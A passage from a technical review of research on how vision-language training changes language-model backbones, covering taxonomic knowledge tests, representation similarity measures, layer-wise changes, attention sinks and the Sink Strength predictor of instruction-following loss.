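A high score therefore rules out a large rearrangement of the items tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the model kept every ability. Nor does a low score show that the model lost any, since a model can compute the same answer from differently arranged vectors.

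### Written questions about categories

Qin and colleagues combined such measures with behavioural tests. They studied taxonomic knowledge (which categories contain which others) because they expected images to affect it more than most kinds of linguistic knowledge.

Their main test, TaxonomiGQA, adapts GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a list of its objects and their attributes, which Qin and colleagues turned into a written description. They kept yes/no questions about a single object and made further versions by replacing the object with broader categories from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. For instance, a question about dogs also became a question about canines and one about mammals. For each of these questions, they wrote four decoys that name something absent from the scene.

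The result has 1,342 scenes and 29,604 questions, of which 20,270 use a broader category. With the decoys, there are 148,020 items, all text. A model gets credit for a question only if it also answers all four decoys correctly, so guessing at random on each item would earn credit about 3% of the time. The models had to choose between "yes" and "no", so they couldn't lose points for long or badly formatted replies.

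Qin and colleagues scored the models in three ways. Overall accuracy counts every question equally. Conditional accuracy measures how often a model gets the broader versions of a question right when it got the original right. Hierarchical consistency requires the model to get the original and all its broader versions right. A model that correctly answers the original question about dogs and the broader ones about canines and animals, but misses the one about mammals, has a conditional accuracy of two thirds on those questions and a consistency of zero.

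The VLM beat its text-only counterpart in six of the seven pairs, all except LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which is built on Qwen2-7B, had the clearest leads.

Some of the VLMs had seen GQA questions in training, so Qin and colleagues checked whether they had memorised the answers. The VLMs answered 89% to 99% of the original questions correctly with the scene description, but only 49% to 60% without it. This rules out memorisation as the main explanation, but the VLMs may still have benefited from practice with similar questions. Practice on GQA itself also explains the results poorly, because LLaVA-1.5 trained on GQA and gained nothing, while Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo gained the most without training on it, according to Qin and colleagues' list of training data.

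Molmo's lead may also come from its training to follow instructions, which its text-only counterpart, the raw pretrained Qwen2-7B, did not have. In any pair, a difference in how readily the models answer "yes" could also affect the comparison. A model that answers "yes" too often gets the decoys wrong, even if it has learned the categories well.

### Little change in the knowledge itself

Qin and colleagues considered two explanations for the VLMs' better performance. Training on images might have changed the information about categories encoded in the models, or it might have improved how the models use the information they already encoded.

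They tested the first explanation with direct questions, such as whether a cat is a feline. The test has 1,380 questions, covering 276 true pairs of a concept and a category and four false pairs for each true one. Most VLMs and their counterparts did well, and about equally so, except for the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision.

They also compared how the models' output matrices arrange concepts. They first transformed the rows using a published method that makes the inner product between two concepts reflect their place in a hierarchy. They then used RSA to compare the VLM, its counterpart and WordNet, averaging the results over 100 random samples of 100 concepts.

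In the last test, Qin and colleagues used the token embeddings at the models' input. They measured how much higher each concept's cosine similarity was to a related concept in the taxonomy than to four unrelated ones. The last two columns of the table give the average gap.

| Text-only model and VLM | RSA, VLM and WordNet | RSA, text-only model and WordNet | RSA, VLM and text-only model | Embedding gap, VLM | Embedding gap, text-only model |
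|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-Instruct, LLaVA-Next | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Instruct, LLaVA-OneVision | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2, Molmo | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
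| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

No VLM's representations were closer to WordNet than its language-only counterpart's, and none had a larger gap between related and unrelated concepts in its embeddings. The only statistically significant difference in this gap was that Qwen2.5-VL's was slightly smaller than Qwen2.5's. Qwen2.5-VL still had one of the largest leads on TaxonomiGQA, so better-organised word vectors can't explain that lead.

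Qin and colleagues point out that the two pairs with the clearest leads also have the lowest RSA, 0.95 and 0.96, though they still consider these values very high. Measuring the RSA between two text-only models trained from the same backbone would show whether 0.95 is unusual after training of any kind.

These vector comparisons cover only the embeddings and the output matrix, so they could miss changes in the layers between them. As the rotated model shows, those layers could produce hidden states that no longer fit an intact output matrix. Such a severe mismatch is unlikely, because most of the VLMs answered the direct questions well, but subtler changes in the middle layers are still possible.

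### Better use of the knowledge in context

For the second explanation, Qin and colleagues looked at hidden states in only the Qwen2.5 pair while the models processed TaxonomiGQA questions. They used questions where "no" is the right answer for both the real category and the decoys, so that a difference between the two groups wouldn't just reflect different correct answers.

The first analysis measured how much more similar the hidden state of a word in the description, such as "dog", was to that of the category in the question, such as "mammal", than to that of the closest decoy. In most layers of both models, when this difference was larger, the model tended to be more likely to answer correctly. The link was often stronger in the VLM, and it reversed in some layers of the text-only model. For Qwen and Qwen-VL, the trend was much weaker when the analysis used the average decoy instead of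 the closest one.

The second analysis used the last hidden state of the final layer, which summarises the whole question. Qin and colleagues reduced these vectors to the two directions in which they vary most, then fitted a line to separate questions with a real category from those with a decoy. The line made substantially fewer errors for the VLM than for the text-only model. The distinction is therefore more prominent in the VLM, but the text-only model might encode it just as clearly in the discarded directions.

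Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images left the models' taxonomic knowledge largely unchanged but improved their ability to use it in a task. Similarly, a person might know that whales are mammals but forget this when a question about mammals mentions a whale. They add that their evidence is statistical, not causal. The clearer separation might produce the better answers, or both might result from some other change, such as more practice at reading scene descriptions. Changing the hidden states and checking whether the answers change would help to distinguish these explanations.

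Qin and colleagues also looked for a reason why images in particular might help. Members of some categories, such as equines, look alike, while members of others, such as animals in general, don't. Using photographs from a separate collection, they found that Qwen2.5-VL did better on categories whose members look alike (slope 0.52, standard error 0.19). The text-only model's slope was too small to distinguish from zero (0.23, standard error 0.17). But the difference between the slopes, 0.29, is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.25, if we treat the two estimates as independent. They call this part of their work preliminary.

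### The Llama pairs as a check

Two of the seven pairs may have had frozen backbones, which would make them a useful control. Llama 3.2 Vision takes in images through cross-attention. Meta's model card describes the vision part as a separately trained adapter that works with the pretrained Llama 3.1, which is consistent with a frozen backbone but doesn't confirm it. Vercel, which offers access to the model, says the language weights stayed frozen. Qin and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as arguing for freezing the language part during multimodal training.

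If the weights did stay frozen, Llama 3.2 Vision should process text exactly as Llama 3.1 does, because the usual software skips the cross-attention layers when the input has no image. Yet both versions of Llama 3.2 Vision beat their Llama 3.1 counterparts on TaxonomiGQA, and the pretrained version also differed on the direct questions about categories.

This could be because the prompts or the numerical precision differed, or because Meta started from a checkpoint other than the public Llama 3.1. The instruction-tuned version also went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could have changed the language weights, though this wouldn't explain the difference in the pretrained pair.

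The embedding test is weak evidence that the weights weren't numerically identical. Identical embeddings, tested on the same concepts, would give a test statistic that is zero or undefined, but Qin and colleagues report 1.34 for the pretrained pair and −0.09 for the instruction-tuned one. Either training or different rounding could cause this. Since both models are public, subtracting one set of weights from the other would settle the question.

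Whether the Llama backbones changed affects how to interpret the other pairs. If they didn't, something other than training raised the VLMs' scores, and it may have done so in other pairs too. If they did, the Llama pairs are two more cases of a VLM doing better on text. Either way, skill with images is unlikely to explain the pretrained version's higher score. It answered 63% of the original questions correctly when given the photograph, only slightly more than the 60% it got from the question alone, but 91% when given the written description.

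### Earlier comparisons on word meaning and syntax

Qin and colleagues' conclusion agrees with older work on smaller models. In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) tested whether images give a model better representations of words and sentences. They used two extensions of BERT. VisualBERT was trained on captioned photographs, and VideoBERT on the speech and frames of about 300,000 cooking videos. For each, they also trained a text-only version on the same captions or speech.

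This design separates the effect of the images from the effect of their accompanying text. VisualBERT is closer to a modern VLM because it started from pretrained text-only weights, while VideoBERT started from scratch.

Yun and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from a model's vectors. The table gives VisualBERT's scores as percentages. The first test is to choose the better of two ways to achieve a physical goal, such as taking the gloss off furniture, so guessing would score 50%. The next four tests concern sentence structure, such as which words refer to the same thing. In the last test, the probe receives only a noun's vector and has to predict the adjective that described the noun.

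| Test | Original BERT | Trained on captions | Trained on captions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 55.4 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Who does what to whom | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Words for the same thing | 95.9 | 94.9 | 95.1 |
| Properties such as awareness | 83.7 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Relations between nouns | 76.3 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| Adjective from noun | 96.8 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

On the four tests of sentence structure, training on captions lowered the scores by 1.0 to 1.9 points, and adding images changed them by −0.1 to +0.6 points. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between captions and the news and web text in the tests. These results support Amariucai and Warstadt's suspicion that captions, more than images, had weakened the extensions of BERT that Iki and Aizawa tested.

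Images helped most with physical common sense. VisualBERT gained up to 3.0 points when Yun and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the encoder, but less with simpler probes. VideoBERT gained 1.3 points at most. VideoBERT's scores on sentence structure rose by only about half a point. Yun and colleagues conclude that the margins are too small to show a general benefit for language, but they don't rule out that images can help models learn meaning, since both models learned from narrow kinds of data.

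In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about syntactic categories such as nouns and verbs. They trained small networks from scratch on about 37,500 utterances that one child heard and 600,000 video frames from a camera on the child's head, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Even when trained without the frames, the networks learned word vectors that formed separate clusters for nouns and verbs, and smaller ones for groups such as animals and clothing.

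Adding the frames lowered perplexity from 24.8 to 22.1. The improvement was greatest for words that are easier to connect with something visible, including nouns and verbs. But the frames didn't fundamentally change how the networks represented language. These networks had no earlier language training, so the result concerns how images affect language learning and doesn't show how they change a pretrained backbone.

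### Changes by layer

None of these comparisons measures how much vision-language training changes the pretrained backbone's hidden states at each layer. Two studies from 2026 measure this for other kinds of training, but their results differ on where the largest changes occur.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained all the weights of four language models on text tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The largest, Llama 2 7B, is Vicuna's base model, and they trained it at the learning rate used in LLaVA-1.5's second stage. In all four models, the hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, which in Llama 2 7B means the last three or four.

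Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found the largest changes in the middle layers. They used low-rank adapters in the attention layers to train Llama 3.2 Vision to estimate floodwater depth from about 610,000 computer-generated street scenes. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 480 images. The table shows CKA at several of the model's 40 layers, numbered from 0.

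| Layer | CKA with the original model |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 |
| 13 | 0.46 |
| 17 | 0.40 (the lowest) |
| 23 to 38 | 0.68 to 0.78 |

The rise after layer 17 could happen even if later layers didn't undo the change. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so if both models add similar large vectors in later layers, these can outweigh an earlier difference that is still there, as the large coordinate did in the four-word example.

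Both studies found that the layers that changed most weren't the most important for the new task. Fuad and colleagues trained probes to predict the water's depth from the hidden states at the eight cross-attention layers. The probes failed at layer 18 and below and succeeded from layer 23 onwards, where CKA was higher. When Fuad and colleagues put adapters in only five of the eight cross-attention layers, excluding layer 13, the average error rose from 0.40 to 0.80 centimetres, but 95% of the estimates were within 5 centimetres. Much of the change in the middle layers was therefore unnecessary for a fairly accurate model.

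Li and colleagues ranked the connections between a model's components by estimating how much corrupting the signal through each one would change the answer. They confirmed the estimates by corrupting the 400 highest-ranked connections, which lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones. The layers with the most important connections were often not those that had changed most, so where hidden states moved is a poor guide to where a model gained or lost an ability.

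Li and colleagues also found that training a model on one task usually made it worse at an unrelated one, and more so when the two tasks relied on the same components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. Vision-language training could similarly damage a model's ability to read long texts if reading a question about a photograph relies on the same components, but Li and colleagues tested only text.

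Neither study shows what happens when a language model first becomes a VLM. Li and colleagues' models never received images. Llama 3.2 Vision had already learned to process images before Fuad and colleagues trained it, and they compared its hidden states on pictures of floods, so the middle-layer changes may concern vision more than language. The studies also trained different weights and measured change differently. Any of these differences could explain why one found changes in late layers and the other found them in earlier layers. LLaVA-style training introduces new kinds of input and teaches the model to answer differently, so it could plausibly change both the middle and the last layers.

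In robot-control models built on VLMs, how much the text representations change seems to depend on the training recipe. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used CKA, averaged over layers, to compare such models with the VLMs they came from. In π0.5, the vectors at text positions changed much more than those at image positions. In OpenVLA, the text vectors stayed closer to the original and the image vectors changed more. The text tokens in both models can attend to the images, so the change at text positions may partly reflect a change in how the model processes pictures. Ruling this out would require a comparison on text-only inputs.

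Similarity measures can also compare a model's representations of two inputs, which can look like a before-and-after comparison. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compares a VLM's hidden states for a question about a picture with those for the same question about a caption. Greater similarity means that the model treats pictures and captions more alike. It doesn't show that the text representations changed, because the image representations could have moved towards them.

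### Other languages

Every comparison in this section between models trained with and without images used English text. Li and colleagues' translation tasks involved French, but their training had no images. The results therefore don't show whether vision-language training changes a backbone's representations of Basque or Thai more than those of English, though the replies of models trained on English image data give good reason to suspect that it does.

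Pikabea and colleagues' models could help test why the version trained only on English image data fails to answer in German. Their backbone, Salamandra, is known, and some versions were trained with multilingual text while others weren't. Researchers could run the same English, German and Russian sentences, without images, through Salamandra and each trained version, then compute CKA between the original and trained representations for every layer and language. If the English-only version had changed about equally in all three languages, its failure would more likely come from a small change that affects the choice of language than from a general disruption of its German.

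## Changes in attention after vision-language training

Measures such as CKA and RSA don't show whether a change in hidden states is harmful. Choi and colleagues trace the lower scores on tests such as IFEval after vision-language training to damaged attention at a single early position, the attention sink.

### The attention sink

In each attention head, the current token's hidden state produces a vector called the query, and every token the head can see produces one called the key. The dot product of the query with a token's key, after scaling, is that token's score $l_p$. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

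$$a_p = \frac{e^{l_p}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. Suppose a head looks for quotation marks in ten words that contain none. If every word scores 0, each gets 10% of the attention, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant words to the hidden state. Trained models usually avoid this by giving a high score to the first token. If that token scores 5, it gets 94% of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing because it takes little information from that token. If a quotation mark then appears and scores 8, it gets 95% of the attention and the first token gets 5%.

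Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and showed how much models depend on it. When they ran Llama 2 13B on a long book and let each token attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. When each token could attend to the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position matters rather than their content. Xiao and colleagues think the first tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them.

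The attention sink can absorb a large share of a model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues measured 46.7% of attention on the first token, averaged over all layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that the sink is useful because it stops tokens from mixing too much information with one another.

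A model can also work well without a sink if it learns to do so from the start. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that no sink formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters when their attention weights didn't have to add up to 1. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate that can turn down a head's output, and the gated models had no sink and performed better than those without the gate. A weak sink is therefore not necessarily a problem, but losing one could harm a model that learned to rely on it.

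### From a weight change to a broken instruction

Choi and colleagues' proposed explanation starts with very large values in the hidden states of sink tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few hidden-state values were up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these large values occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

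Vision-language training changes the matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ that produce queries and keys. If training adds $\Delta W$ to one of these matrices, the query or key for a head's input $\xi$ changes by $\Delta W\,\xi$, so a larger input produces a larger change. Choi and colleagues argue that the same update therefore changes the attention sink's score more than the scores of ordinary tokens.

If the sink's score falls, other tokens receive more attention. In the ten-word example, a drop from 5 to 3 raises the combined share of the ten words from 6% to 33%, and the head again mixes in irrelevant material. Choi and colleagues suggest that the model breaks rules such as "use no commas" more often because obeying them requires steady attention to the exact words in the text. On their account, factual knowledge survives because it is stored in the feed-forward layers.

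The amplification step is less certain than it looks, because nearly all current language models rescale a hidden state before it reaches $W_q$ and $W_k$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the rule for a hidden state $h$ with $d$ coordinates as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For example, suppose a sink token has hidden state (1000, 1, 1, 1) and an ordinary token has (1, −1, 1, 1). Normalization changes the first to about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002) and leaves the second unchanged. Both vectors now have length 2, so the sink token's input is no larger than the ordinary token's, but it is more concentrated in one coordinate.

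Amplification is still possible because the model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which may be high for the coordinates that the sink uses. The strength of the amplification depends on those scales and on whether training changes the matching columns of $W_q$ and $W_k$, not on the raw size of the activations. Choi and colleagues found that the difference in input size between the sink and other tokens was only about 1.12 times larger with image tokens present.

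One test of the learned scales in Qwen3-VL replaced the ten largest values in each layer with the layer's average. Doing this to three sets of scales at once (those for the head's input, queries and keys) lowered the IFEval score by 44.4 points, while the losses from changing each set separately added up to 20.0. IFEval performance evidently depends on these values, and one set can partly make up for damage to another. IFEval is the only benchmark reported for this test, so the drop could reflect general damage to the model's language. The test also doesn't show that training on images disturbs these scales. The query and key scales in Qwen3-VL differed from those in Qwen3-8B by at most 2.9%.

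### Sink Strength

To compare backbones before any training on images, Choi and colleagues defined a measure called Sink Strength:

$$S = \text{median}\,\log\frac{a_{\text{sink}}}{1-a_{\text{sink}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the attention weight on the position that a head attends to most. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of this weight to the total weight on all other positions. The median covers all heads and query positions in roughly the last ten layers. The measurement uses 15 short prompts and takes about eight seconds for a 7B model.

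The formula $1/(1+e^{-S})$ converts $S$ back to the share of attention on the sink, so an $S$ of zero means the sink gets half. Qwen3-8B has an $S$ of 2.36, which means that its typical head puts 91% of its attention on the sink. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an $S$ of 1.18, which corresponds to 76%.

Under this definition, the favoured position can be any token, including a meaningful one, so a head that puts 95% of its attention on the previous word for a good reason counts as having a strong sink.

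### A limit on how much attention can leak

A strong sink should survive a larger disturbance, and Choi and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. For one head and one query, let $G$ be the log-odds of attention on the sink in the original model. $S$ is the median of these values. Let $\delta_p$ be the change in position $p$'s score after training, and let $B$ be the largest change in any position's score relative to the sink's:

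$$B=\max_{p\neq\text{sink}}\left|\delta_p-\delta_{\text{sink}}\right|$$

The ratio of attention off the sink to attention on it was $e^{-G}$ before training. Each other position's attention can grow by a factor of at most $e^B$ relative to the sink's, so the new ratio is at most $e^{B-G}$. If $a'_{\text{sink}}$ is the sink's new share, it follows that

$$1-a'_{\text{sink}} \le \sigma(B-G), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{e^x}{1+e^x}.$$

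In the ten-word example, $G$ is $5-\log 10$, or about 2.70, and $B$ is 2. The bound is $\sigma(-0.70)$, or 33%, which equals the share that leaked because every word's score rose by the same amount relative to the sink's.

The table gives the median $G$ and $B$ for seven VLMs and the bound that a head with both values would have. The last column is about query and key normalisation, a design choice that Choi and colleagues think protects the sink.

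| VLM | $G$ | Sink's share before | $B$ | Most that could be off the sink after | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2.36 | 91% | 2.06 | 43% | Per head |
| InternVL3.5 | 2.36 | 91% | 2.47 | 53% | Per head |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.44 | 81% | 2.53 | 75% | None |
| InternVL3 | 1.18 | 76% | 3.40 | 90% | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.18 | 76% | 5.01 | 98% | None |
| MolmoE-1B | 1.34 | 79% | 4.19 | 95% | Per layer |
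| Molmo2-O | 0.24 | 56% | 3.25 | 95% | Per layer |

For Qwen3-VL, $B-G$ is −0.30 and $\sigma(-0.30)$ is 0.43, so such a head would keep at least 57% of its attention on the sink. For Qwen2.5-VL, $B-G$ is 3.83, so the lower bound is only 2%.

These figures are illustrations, because the bound applies to each head separately and the head with the median $G$ may not have the median $B$. They also measure how much attention could have leaked, which may be more than actually did. $B$ depends on the position that changed most, even if that position receives very little attention. If a token's share rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% while the others barely change, $B$ is 4.6 even though almost no attention has moved.

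Choi and colleagues also measured how much attention the trained backbones place on the first token. The share was 74% in InternVL3.5, 70% in Qwen3-VL, 50% in LLaVA-OneVision, 25% in Molmo2-O, 3% in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.005% in InternVL3. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, which have the highest shares, also lost the least on IFEval. But the IFEval losses of LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 differ by only one point, even though LLaVA-OneVision's share is 10,000 times InternVL3's.

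The InternVL3 figure is probably so low because most heads in its reference model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, favoured a position other than the first token to begin with. If so, attention on the first token is weak evidence of how much of the original sink survived. The sink probably didn't vanish, because a drop in the typical head from 76% on the first token to 0.005% would require $B$ to be at least 11, and the median is 3.40.

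### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation rescales the queries and keys after $W_q$ and $W_k$ produce them. It divides each vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and then applies learned scales. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that this gives the same result for a vector and any positive multiple of it. If a head's input is ten times larger, so is the query, and the division cancels the difference.

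Choi and colleagues derive an upper limit on $B$ that grows with the length of the head's inputs unless the model uses per-head normalisation, which removes this dependence. A smaller upper limit doesn't prove that the actual disturbance is smaller, but the measured $B$ was also lower in the two models with per-head normalisation (2.06 and 2.47) than in the three without any normalisation (2.53 to 5.01).

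Developers apply the step using either a separate divisor for each head or a single divisor for all heads in a layer (*SwiftQK*, 2026).

| | Query in head 1 | Query in head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Normalised per head | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Normalised per layer | (1.19, 1.59) | (0.12, 0.16) |

Per-head normalisation gives the two queries the same length. With a shared divisor, head 2's query is one seventh as long as it would be with its own divisor, and all its scores shrink in proportion. If a sink's score would have been 5 higher than each of the ten words' scores, it is now 0.7 higher, and the sink's share of the attention falls from 94% to 17%.

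Both versions cancel the size of the input, so a shared divisor protects against amplification. With a shared divisor, however, some heads may never form a strong sink. Choi and colleagues found that only 8.5% of the attention patterns they examined in Olmo-3, the per-layer backbone of Molmo2-O, put more than 88% of attention on the sink, compared with 58% of those in Qwen3-8B.

Training could compensate for this by giving head 2 larger learned scales. A shared divisor therefore allows weak heads but doesn't guarantee them. For example, MolmoE-1B's backbone also uses per-layer normalisation, but its $S$ is 1.34, higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. It loses 9.4 points on IFEval, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL. In this case, the measured strength of the sink predicts the loss better than the type of normalisation does.

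### Predicting losses from the backbone alone

Across the six pairs of released models, Sink Strength predicts the order of the IFEval losses with a rank correlation of 0.97. Choi and colleagues also report 0.97 for both EQ-Bench and GSM8K, and 0.88 for GPQA.

Two of the backbones appear twice, so the six pairs give only four different values of $S$. Four backbones would fall into the right order by chance once in 24 tries.

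Choi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to five pairs and used it to predict the sixth, repeating this for each pair. The average error was 2.5 points, compared with 4.4 for guessing the mean. But in four of the six predictions, the five fitted pairs included another VLM with the same backbone, which makes the test easier than predicting the loss for a new backbone.

The larger panel of 17 pairs, which has 12 different values of $S$, gives a correlation of 0.88. A good part of this correlation could come from the contrast between the VLMs built on Qwen3, which has per-head normalisation, and the rest. The Qwen3 VLMs lose little and have high $S$, while the others lose more and have lower $S$. Qwen3 is also newer than the other Qwen backbones and differs from them in training data and reinforcement learning, any of which might make it harder to damage.

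The correlation is still 0.81 among the nine VLMs whose backbones have no query-key normalisation, so $S$ carries some information beyond the presence of that step. Model size may explain part of this correlation, since $S$ rises from 0.90 to 1.39 as Qwen2.5 grows from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models tend to lose less. Among the six VLMs with per-head normalisation, the correlation is −0.34, but it means little because four of them have the same $S$.

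Sink Strength's predictions for individual models can be far off. It can't explain, for example, why Ovis2-8B lost so much more than Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, since all three share a backbone. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral and Idefics3 have backbones with almost equal $S$ (−0.19 and −0.21), yet one lost 10.9 points and the other 22.7. Sink Strength is useful for ranking candidate backbones by risk, as Choi and colleagues intend, but the training recipe can matter just as much.

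A good predictor of the damage is not necessarily its cause. If losing the sink causes the damage, then when two VLMs share a backbone, the one whose attention changed more (larger $B$) should lose more. This holds for Qwen2.5-VL, which has a larger $B$ than InternVL3 and lost slightly more, but not for InternVL3.5, which has a larger $B$ than Qwen3-VL and lost less. Adding $B$ to the prediction also lowers the correlation across the six pairs from 0.97 to 0.89.

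Attention on the first token also does not explain which prompts a model fails. Within each VLM, this attention differed by at most 0.02 between the IFEval prompts the model passed and those it failed. Choi and colleagues conclude that the damaged sink is a property of the whole model, not of particular prompts, but the result would look the same if the sink had nothing to do with the failures.

### Image and text training from the same 3B model

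The released models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, so Choi and colleagues trained two models from the same backbone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and the other on Tülu, a collection of text-only instructions. Both runs used the same batch size, learning rate and number of updates. The table shows Sink Strength and IFEval scores during training.

| Updates | Images, $S$ | Images, IFEval | Text only, $S$ | Text only, IFEval |
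|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.41 | 59.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 36.8 | 0.65 | 53.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.35 | 34.2 | 0.61 | 55.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 39.7 | 0.58 | 54.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 43.6 | 0.58 | 55.8 |

By the end of training, the typical head's share of attention on the attention sink had fallen from 60% to 55% in the image run and risen to 64% in the text run. The image run also lost 16.3 points on IFEval, compared with 4.1 for the text run.

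The weakening of the sink can't have caused the loss of instruction following, because the loss came first. In the first 1,000 updates on images, the IFEval score fell by 23.1 points while the sink became stronger. After that, the sink weakened and the score rose by 6.8 points. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in timing and say that $S$ indicates a run's final state, not when the model loses the ability.

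This is a fair defence of $S$ as a predictor, because the backbone's starting value of 0.41 lies between those of the Molmo2-O and InternVL3-2B backbones, and the final loss of 16.3 points lies between their losses of 18.7 and 12.2. But it doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is correct. $S$ could instead reflect something else that makes a backbone resistant to change, such as how thoroughly its developers trained it.

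The answers in the training data could explain the early drop even if the attention sink played no part. LLaVA-1.5's data has many very short answers, and a model could learn from them within 1,000 updates to reply too briefly for many IFEval prompts. Tülu has different tasks and answers, so comparing the two runs doesn't show that the images caused the drop.

As another control, Choi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaling the noise in each attention and feed-forward matrix to match the size of the difference between that model and Qwen2.5-VL. The IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 10.7, more than six times the drop for Qwen2.5-VL. Like the LoRA runs on Pythia, this result suggests that the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size.

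### Adding normalisation after pretraining

Per-head normalisation may protect the sink, but it did not help when Choi and colleagues added it to a vulnerable backbone. They inserted it into Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with all learned scales set to 1, then put this model and an unmodified copy through LLaVA's two training stages. The modified model did worse than the copy throughout. At the first checkpoint they tested, it scored only 11 on IFEval, compared with 59.9 for the original language model.

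They conclude that normalisation protects the model only if the other weights have adapted to it during pretraining. That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of protection because inserting normalisation probably broke the model before training on images began. Qwen2.5 had learned to use the lengths of its queries and keys, and normalisation with scales of 1 erases them. Testing the modified model on text before any further training would show how much damage the insertion did.

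Choi and colleagues suggest switching off normalisation in Qwen3 during image training to see whether its IFEval score collapses. This would have the same problem in reverse, since Qwen3's weights developed with normalisation in place. A fairer test would be to pretrain two small language models that differ only in per-head normalisation, then train both on the same images. This would take more compute, but it would separate the effect of normalisation from the effects of other differences between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5.

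Their other attempted repair, mixing a VLM's weights with those of its reference model, also failed to restore the lost IFEval points.

### Wings and the shift across layers

Two years earlier, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *WINGS*, had already linked the loss of text-only ability to attention. They used prompts with an image in the middle of the text. For each layer, they added up the attention that went to the text before the image and did the same for the text after it. This gives two curves across the layers. Their measure of attention shift is

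$$\text{Shift} = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\rho\left(A_{\text{before}},A_{\text{after}}\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two curves and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The shift is 0 if attention to both pieces of text rises and falls together through the layers, and 2 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Across more than 100 VLMs, those with a larger shift in attention tended to do worse on text-only tests. Zhang and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that the model relies too heavily on the image and too little on the text after it.

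Wings, the proposed remedy, adds two small attention modules to each layer, in parallel with the existing attention. One attends to the original image vectors and the other to the original text vectors. A router uses the layer's attention weights to set how much of each module's output to add. The first stage of training updates the connector and the image modules. The second stage also trains the text modules, the router and the backbone.

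Zhang and colleagues compared Wings with an ordinary VLM that had the same backbone, Qwen1.5-7B, and the same vision encoder and training data.

| Test | Original backbone | Ordinary VLM | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 60.9 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 69.4 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
| RACE, high-school level (reading) | 71.1 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 56.8 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
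| MBPP (short programs) | 37.5 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.0 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| MMMU (college-level image questions) | | 35.1 | 39.9 |
| MMBench (general image questions) | | 70.9 | 70.5 |

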